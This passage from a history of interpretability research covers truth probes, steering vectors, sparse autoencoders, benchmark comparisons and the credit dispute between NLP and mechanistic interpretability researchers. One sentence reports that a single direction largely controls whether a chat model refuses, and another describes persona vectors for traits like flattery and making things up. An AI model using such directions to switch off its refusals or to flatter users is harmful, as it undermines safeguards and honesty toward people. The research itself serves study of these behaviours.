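$$(p_+ + p_- - 1)^2 + \min(p_+, p_-)^2$$

The first term is zero if the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to one, as they should. The second term stops the probe from answering 50% every time. The probe often gave the right answer even when the model's own output was wrong.

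This formula is not specific to truth, though. In principle, a probe could also reach zero by giving "yes" a probability of one for every question about animals and zero for every other question. The method works only if truth is easier to find in the hidden states than other properties that fit the formula. Zou and colleagues report that their reading vectors did much better than this method on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT.

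In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark wrote simple statements labelled true or false, for instance about which country a city is in, and subtracted the average hidden state of the false ones from that of the true ones. The resulting direction classified new statements about as well as trained probes did, and adding it to the hidden states changed the model's judgement more effectively than adding the probes' directions. They called the method mass-mean probing, which is another name for the difference of means.

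Kenneth Li and colleagues, working independently of Turner's group, used probes to find the attention heads whose outputs differ most between true and false statements, and shifted only those heads' outputs. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction largely determines whether a chat model refuses a request.

### Which earlier work the papers cite

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering vectors back to analogies between word vectors. The papers themselves acknowledge this history very unevenly.

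| Earlier work | Subramani and colleagues | Turner and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikolov and colleagues, word-vector arithmetic | Not cited | Cited | Cited |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues, gender direction | Not cited | Not cited | Cited |
| Alain and Bengio, linear probes | Not cited | Cited | Cited |
| Kim and colleagues, concept activation vectors | Not cited | Not cited | Cited |
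| Giulianelli and colleagues, correcting verbs | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |
| Elazar and colleagues, *Amnesic Probing* | Not cited | Not cited | Cited |
| Subramani and colleagues, steering vectors | (own work) | Cited | Not cited |

The paper with the fewest of these citations, by Subramani and colleagues, comes from the NLP side. It describes its sentiment offset as vector arithmetic without mentioning the research that made the idea famous, though it does cite earlier methods for controlling text by changing hidden states, including a 2019 system that used a classifier's gradients. Turner and colleagues credit Subramani and colleagues for the term "steering vector" and explain how the two methods differ, so here the term moved from NLP to mechanistic interpretability with its source credited.

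Belinkov publicly criticised Zou and colleagues for neglecting earlier research, but at least one version of their paper cites most of the work in the table, as well as Belinkov's review of probing. That version cites Bolukbasi and colleagues only for finding gender bias in word vectors and doesn't mention that their method resembles the reading vector.

According to the same paper, an approach centred on representations "currently has no analogue in machine learning". Its related work section contradicts this by covering probes and concept activation vectors. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) also describes the field as different from probing because it compares contrasting inputs, but training a probe to separate two classes does that too.

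The most important omission is the work of Giulianelli and colleagues, who steered a language model along a learned direction four years before any of these papers.

### Sparse autoencoders

All of these methods require someone to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder finds many directions at once from unlabelled text. It consists of an encoder, which turns a hidden state $h$ into a long list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds the hidden state as

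$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_k z_k d_k$$

Training makes $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible while keeping few of the $z_k$ active. Each vector $d_k$ is a candidate feature, which researchers usually have a language model label, for example as "Golden Gate Bridge", based on texts where $z_k$ is large. Adding $d_k$ to the hidden states steers the model toward that feature. There are many more of these vectors than hidden-state dimensions because models appear to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which mechanistic researchers call superposition.

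Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had used the same term in 2016 for word senses. They argued that the vector for "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of separate vectors for its senses, such as clothing and a drawn match. They recovered these sense vectors with sparse coding, which likewise rebuilds each vector from a few entries in a large dictionary. Saphra and Wiegreffe list NLP papers on sparse representations from 2018 onwards. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues name sparse sentence embeddings from 2018 as a precedent. The later work in mechanistic interpretability added a trained encoder, applied the idea to hidden states in context and used the results to intervene on the model.

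Sparse autoencoders also share a problem with probes. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In several settings, the resulting features scored about as well on standard measures of interpretability as features from trained models. Researchers therefore need to compare a good score with the score from a random network, as they do for probes.

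### Head-to-head tests

In *AxBench* (January 2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared old and new methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the labels of existing sparse autoencoders. For each concept, they had another language model write 72 texts containing it and used 72 ordinary responses for contrast.

For detection, each method had to distinguish texts with the concept from texts without it, some of which used a related word in a different sense. The score was the probability that the method ranked a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluently it read. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any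 rating is zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Reading vector (linear artificial tomography) | 0.712 | 0.127 |
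| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

The two oldest methods came first and second at detection, although their lead over the third was not statistically significant. A classifier that only counted words, without using the model's internals, scored 0.914, so many of the concepts must have been recognisable from vocabulary. The test is therefore weak evidence about which method best detects abstract concepts.

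The difference of means was computed from 144 labelled texts per concept, while the sparse autoencoder features were first chosen without any. When Wu and colleagues used those texts to choose a better feature for each concept, the sparse autoencoder's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of the gap between the two methods had come from misleading labels on the features, whose directions were nearly good enough for detection.

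The reading vector was also at a disadvantage because Wu and colleagues paired examples at random, whereas Zou and colleagues recommend pairs that differ only in the concept. With random pairing, about half of the pairs would contain two examples of the same class, whose difference carries no consistent information about the concept.

The methods ranked differently at steering. The linear probe, nearly perfect at detection, steered worse than the difference of means and a sparse autoencoder. A probe can use any pattern that separates the classes, as the widest-gap classifier did with (1, 1) in the worked example, and steering along it may not produce the concept. Asking the model to include the concept worked much better than any of these directions. ReFT-r1 did much better than the other directions by training one vector both to detect the concept and to make the desired responses more likely.

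In their benchmark paper, Wu and colleagues credit the difference of means to Marks and Tegmark, although Subramani and colleagues had already used one to steer GPT-2 in 2022. Several of the benchmark's creators are prominent in NLP, and their paper cites Mikolov, Bolukbasi and Giulianelli elsewhere, so unfamiliarity with the older literature can't explain the attribution.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) challenged the poor steering result for sparse autoencoders. They chose and labelled features with a supervised procedure and came close to the benchmark's LoRA score, which would put sparse autoencoders well ahead of the plain difference of means. Their result also suggests that the dictionary already contained the useful directions, and that choosing features by how well they detect a concept, as Wu and colleagues had done, is a poor way to find the ones that steer.

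The older method did much better on a different task, making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that a difference of means between ordinary hidden states scored 84.5 on a combined measure of correct language and relevance, while the same difference between sparse-autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two versions used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

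Plain linear probes still work well as classifiers. Some studies had found that probes on sparse features beat probes on hidden states, but they often used only the last token for the hidden-state probes. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues combined information from all tokens for both kinds of probe, and the advantage of the sparse features shrank.

Sparse autoencoders do better on some tasks. Wu and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which sparse autoencoders gave the best trade-off between stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a compact notation for text patterns) and preserving its other abilities. They also suit exploration, because a probe or a difference of means can find only what someone has already labelled. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known and using a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts nobody has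 specified. The evidence supports this advice better than it supports the claim that one method is best overall.

### Directions in laboratory research

Researchers at AI companies still use the simplest version of the method. In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, computed what they called persona vectors for traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. They prompted a model both to show a trait and to avoid it, averaged the hidden states over each set of responses, and subtracted one average from the other.

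They then projected hidden states onto the vector to see whether a prompt or further training was moving the model toward the trait. They also found that adding the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning made the model acquire less of that trait, apparently because the weights no longer had to change in that direction to fit the training data.

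## 2023 to 2026: The dispute over credit and the merging of the names

The omissions described above drew few public complaints until 2023. One of the first detailed complaints came from within the AI safety community, and NLP researchers soon added their own.

### A charge from inside the safety community

In February 2023 Stephen Casper wrote in a forum post that AI safety researchers had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of research. Casper had recently co-written a broad survey of interpretability in which only one of 21 subsections was about circuits and only four drew heavily on work by safety researchers. Yet Casper had heard people in the AI safety community refer to everything else, a little dismissively, as "traditional interpretability".

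One of Casper's examples was neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues called such neurons "polysemantic" and also used the term "superposition". Casper pointed out that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had described "entangled" representations in 2012, and that many papers on disentangling them had followed. *Zoom In* mentions this literature only once, without a citation. Casper believed that Olah and colleagues knew the earlier work, and acknowledged that a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues discussed it much more thoroughly. In Casper's view, the harm was that two groups were now studying the same problem under different names.

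The two ideas overlap, but "entangled" only describes a representation that mixes several factors, while superposition also offers an explanation of why it mixes them.

Some readers of the post thought the charge was too strong. Casper had compared mechanistic work to program synthesis, the established field of automatically generating programs from a description or examples of what they should do. One reader agreed that mechanistic researchers might learn from that field but objected to calling their work a reinvention of it. Another voted against the post, mainly because they thought reframing and reinventing can be valuable. Casper asked that reader for the argument behind this view.

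A new name can be reasonable when it draws attention to something useful. For example, "residual stream" emphasizes that a hidden state is a running sum. But a researcher can introduce a helpful new name and still cite the old one.

Other readers agreed with Casper and added examples. One pointed out that causal scrubbing, which the post had praised, resembled the work of Geiger's group.

### Complaints from NLP researchers

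Casper's examples came from machine learning in general, but the complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe reprinted from social media in 2024 were mostly about NLP. Jacob Andreas joked in 2023 that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel, who had developed iterative nullspace projection, wrote that many of the claims in one post, other than those about autoencoders, had already been published, and that omitting earlier work was common. Yoav Artzi was reminded of an example in a 2014 paper on word vectors, but granted that current models probably did the same thing much better.

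Other critics had different fields in mind. Tim Davidson was both excited and worried to see mechanistic researchers rediscover that representations can form complicated geometric shapes. An anonymous user thought Anthropic should build on compressed sensing, a signal-processing technique for reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements.

These posts show that several established researchers were annoyed. They are weaker evidence about any particular paper, because they are only a sentence or two long and most don't specify which earlier result the newcomers had missed. Belinkov's complaint about Zou and colleagues is easier to check, and their reference list shows that it is only partly right.

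According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. Nanda had said something similar in 2022, when a reader asked why safety researchers dismissed academic interpretability. Nanda thought many academics judged an explanation by whether people found it helpful, and that others relied too much on abstractions such as syntax trees and too little on what happens inside the model. But Nanda also admitted not having read widely, and said another coherent explanation for dismissing academic work was that "it's actually great and I'm just being a chauvinist".

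The point about syntax trees applies to some of the 2019 research on attention heads. It doesn't apply to the NLP studies that tested the effects of changing a model's internals, whether by pruning heads, shifting hidden states to correct verbs, or swapping neurons between two runs.

### The BlackboxNLP panel

Belinkov, one of the founders of the BlackboxNLP workshop, publicly asked mechanistic researchers to submit their work to NLP venues, even if they disagreed with other approaches there. BlackboxNLP (2023) listed mechanistic interpretability among the topics for its sixth meeting, held in Singapore on 7 December 2023. The workshop received 66 submissions and accepted 46, including 17 extended abstracts. The organisers also invited mechanistic researchers to join a panel on the divide.

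According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda conceded that mechanistic researchers had started to submit papers to general machine-learning conferences but had not made the same effort with the NLP tracks and workshops that shared their goals. This concession did not address whether their methods were new.

Until 2024, the ACL restricted when authors could post and publicise preprints of papers under review. In 2023, Michael Saxon complained that people studying language models ignored ACL research, but he blamed such rules for part of the problem, because they made it harder for junior NLP researchers to publicise their work.

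### Why the earlier work went unread

Saphra and Wiegreffe's main explanation is that mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision, at a time when machine-learning researchers paid more attention to images than to text. Saphra had found that at ICML 2020, a general machine-learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited work from CVPR, the main vision conference, as cited work from any ACL conference.

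CVPR accepted about 3,050 papers from 2017 to 2019 and ACL about 2,480, according to Khanbayov and Kurban's *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), so CVPR's size doesn't explain this gap. Machine-learning researchers therefore did seem to read less NLP. But many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability came from outside machine learning, so a vision background can't be why they read less NLP. It also can't explain why *Zoom In* said so little about entanglement, a standard topic in machine learning.

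Publication on forums helps explain why NLP researchers missed mechanistic work, but it explains less about their complaint that mechanistic researchers overlooked NLP papers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review by Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves, notes that the most accessible introductions to the field were still scattered across blogs and lists. Some safety researchers also argued against publishing interpretability findings, for fear of speeding up dangerous AI. All this made mechanistic work hard for outsiders to find, whereas the ACL puts NLP papers online for free.

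One effect of publishing on forums was that no reviewer could insist on a related-work section. Comments were a poor substitute. The comment about Kao and colleagues under the logit lens post had little effect on later citations. Formal papers also had gaps in their coverage of related work, including the paper by Subramani and colleagues, which appeared at an ACL venue.

Reading lists probably contributed to the problem, even when they included research from before 2021. Nanda's 2022 list includes the logit lens, a 2019 study of how BERT represents language, and a survey of research on BERT. But Nanda put the two BERT items in the lowest-priority group and wrote that insights from academic interpretability in general had rarely been useful in his own work. A newcomer could find older research through this list but had little encouragement to read it.

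Most of the evidence that senior researchers advised newcomers to read little comes from Casper, who reported often hearing people tell junior researchers to start projects instead of concentrating on the literature. Nanda's list, in which he tells readers which parts of each paper to skip, fits that account. No one seems to have surveyed newcomers about the advice they received.

Separate conferences probably kept the groups apart even after both began publishing formally. The first academic conference papers to use the label "mechanistic" for their own work appeared in 2023 at ICLR, another machine-learning meeting. In slides for a November 2024 talk, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that mechanistic researchers still rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, "despite outreach". The preprint policy had ended a few months earlier, which suggests it wasn't the only obstacle, although that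 may be too little time to change where people submit.

### How NLP researchers cite

NLP researchers themselves don't have an especially good record of citing older work. Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten Knowledge*, studied the reference lists of about 71,500 NLP papers. About 62% of the cited papers were published in the five years before the paper that cited them, and only 17% were more than ten years old. The share of references at least ten years old peaked at about 30% in 2014 and fell to about 17.5% by 2021.

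*Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) compared NLP with 20 broad fields and with machine learning. The average reference in an NLP paper was 9.4 years old, the lowest average but barely below those of medicine, engineering and machine learning. Linguistics, one of NLP's parent fields, averaged 11.6 years. NLP's citation of older work had fallen 12.8% from its peak, compared with 5.5% for machine learning. Wahle and colleagues warn that forgetting too much leads to needless reinvention, which NLP researchers were accusing others of.

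Whether NLP is unusual is less clear. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, looked at about 300,000 preprints in 15 fields. In AI, computer vision and machine learning as well as NLP, the average age of references fell from more than 12 years in 2013 to less than seven in 2022. They attribute the drop to how quickly these fields produce new knowledge.

Wahle and colleagues disagree, because NLP's decline was still 10.4% after they adjusted for the growing number of papers. But older results can become obsolete faster even if the number of papers doesn't grow, and their adjustment would not detect this.

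A preference for recent work can't explain most of the omissions in this history, because the missing papers were recent. Kao and colleagues' paper was seven months old when the logit lens post appeared, and Vig and Belinkov's description of heads that track repeated phrases was less than three years old when the induction-head papers came out. Such a preference might explain why Subramani and colleagues didn't cite the word-vector research of 2013.

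A better explanation is that researchers failed to look outside their own field. NLP researchers also overlooked work from other fields. Kao and colleagues did not cite the 2017 work on image classifiers, and neither of the NLP groups that swapped internal states in 2020 cited the 2018 work on hybrid images.

### A missing count

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often the two communities cite each other. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) is the closest study. It covers 185,384 papers, made up of every paper from two leading NLP conferences between 2018 and 2023 and the papers that these cited or were cited by. A classifier predicted the topics of papers from outside those conferences. Most citations to interpretability papers came from work on other topics, and interpretability ranked second among the conferences' topics at linking different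 parts of the citation network.

NLP interpretability was therefore too well known for a careful newcomer to miss easily. But Mosbach and colleagues treat interpretability as a single topic, so their numbers don't measure how often mechanistic papers cited NLP ones. Separating the two would mean looking up the lead authors' backgrounds and adding forum posts by hand.

For now, the best evidence is the reference lists of individual papers. These can show that a paper left out earlier work, but not whether mechanistic researchers leave out more than others do.

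### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Part of the difficulty is deciding which papers count as mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways in which people use the word:

- The narrow technical sense covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model, meaning steps that turn one internal state into another and help produce the output.
- The broad technical sense covers any research that describes a model's internals.
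- The narrow cultural sense covers any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community.
- The broad cultural sense covers all AI interpretability research.

The table applies these definitions to five kinds of work.

| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name circuit in GPT-2 (Wang and colleagues, 2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
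| Correcting verbs with a probe (Giulianelli and colleagues, 2018) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The logit lens (2020) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probes with control tasks (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| An NLP study that explains a model from its answers alone | No | No | No | Yes |

The second and third rows explain much of the annoyance. An NLP study from 2018 is mechanistic by the narrow technical definition and the logit lens isn't, while the narrow cultural definition reverses this. Andreas said in 2024 that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to depend mainly on who the authors knew.

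An even stricter technical definition requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most early mechanistic work, including work on induction heads, which explains only part of how a model makes its prediction.

In practice, the meaning of "mechanistic" has widened. Researchers have to inspect a network's internals before they can reverse-engineer it, so the term naturally came to include the inspection. Olah said in 2024 that it had become an umbrella term for many things. It now includes even attribution patching, which uses the gradient methods behind saliency maps. Olah had wanted to distance the circuits research from those methods.

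By 2026 the term "mechanistic interpretability" covered linear probes. A forum post that year explained to newcomers that people now used it for almost any method of looking inside a model. The post called the original goal of reverse-engineering "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. One reader thought it perverse to use the term for probes, which don't identify a mechanism. Another confirmed that people did so and linked to the posters from that year's mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML.

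The boundary between probing and mechanistic methods is still unsettled. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey of the field lists them as separate approaches in an early chapter, but later covers probes at length among the tools for understanding a model's middle layers.

Opinions of probing have also changed. Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes" and called them simple, boring and effective.

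### People, money and circuits

NLP researchers had practical reasons to adopt the label. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI risk, had given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. A training programme called MATS brought in people from outside machine learning. When Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked prospective doctoral students which area excited them most, they overwhelmingly named mechanistic interpretability.

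Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the mechanistic community with making interpretability popular. It probably did so among students and funders, but the field was already growing within NLP. Mosbach and colleagues counted 90 interpretability papers at two NLP conferences in 2020 and 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any topic they compared. For most of that period, mechanistic researchers had not yet begun publishing at academic conferences.

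Mechanistic work soon made up a large share of interpretability research at machine-learning conferences too. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers on explaining AI models from three of these conferences in 2023 and 2024. It labelled 19% as mechanistic interpretability and 31% as concept-based explanation, which included sparse autoencoders, and it put some papers in both groups. These percentages are approximate because the researchers checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

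Mechanistic interpretability researchers also influenced what NLP researchers studied. Elena Voita, who had classified and pruned attention heads in translation models in 2019, worked with Javier Ferrando on a 2024 method for tracing how information flows through a language model. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that the circuits approach inspired this research. Earlier NLP work had helped make that approach possible.

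Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some people in the safety community doubt that interpretability will do much to prevent a catastrophe. If that view prevails, some researchers and funding will probably leave the field.

### Joint work since 2024

People from both sides organised ICML's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* in July 2024, including Nanda and Mor Geva, whose research on feed-forward layers came from NLP. David Bau, a co-author of the causal tracing paper, gave the opening talk. At the end of that year, a NeurIPS panel on changing models' internals (*Panel Discussion*, 2024) included Nanda; Atticus Geiger, a co-author of the interchange intervention papers; and Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the name circuit study.

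Surveys have started to use both vocabularies. Mueller and colleagues described their subject as "causal interpretability" in a survey they posted as a preprint in 2024. When the NLP journal *Computational Linguistics* published the survey in March 2026, the title referred to "Mechanistic Interpretability for NLP". Belinkov, who had criticised mechanistic researchers for ignoring earlier work, co-wrote the survey.

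The survey by Barez and colleagues gives more credit to earlier research. Saphra and Geva are among its authors, as is Yanai Elazar, who led the *Amnesic Probing* study. Its history section covers probes, the attention studies, the argument over whether attention explains predictions, and even some research from the 1980s and 1990s. According to the survey, scattered communities gradually came together under the name "mechanistic interpretability".

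Kowalska and Kwaśnicka believe that the clash led to a productive dialogue. The workshops and surveys are evidence of this for the people who organised and wrote them, but are little evidence of what other researchers read. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), another survey, mainly covers work from 2018 onward, with a focus on 2025 and 2026. It allows some exceptions for foundational work, but a strict 2018 cut-off would exclude word-vector arithmetic, the gender direction and the first probes.

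Different names for the same thing also remain a problem. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for studying how models work, reports that research on closely related mechanisms was still spread across papers, preprints and blogs under different terms. The system's developers had to build a specialised index to connect it.
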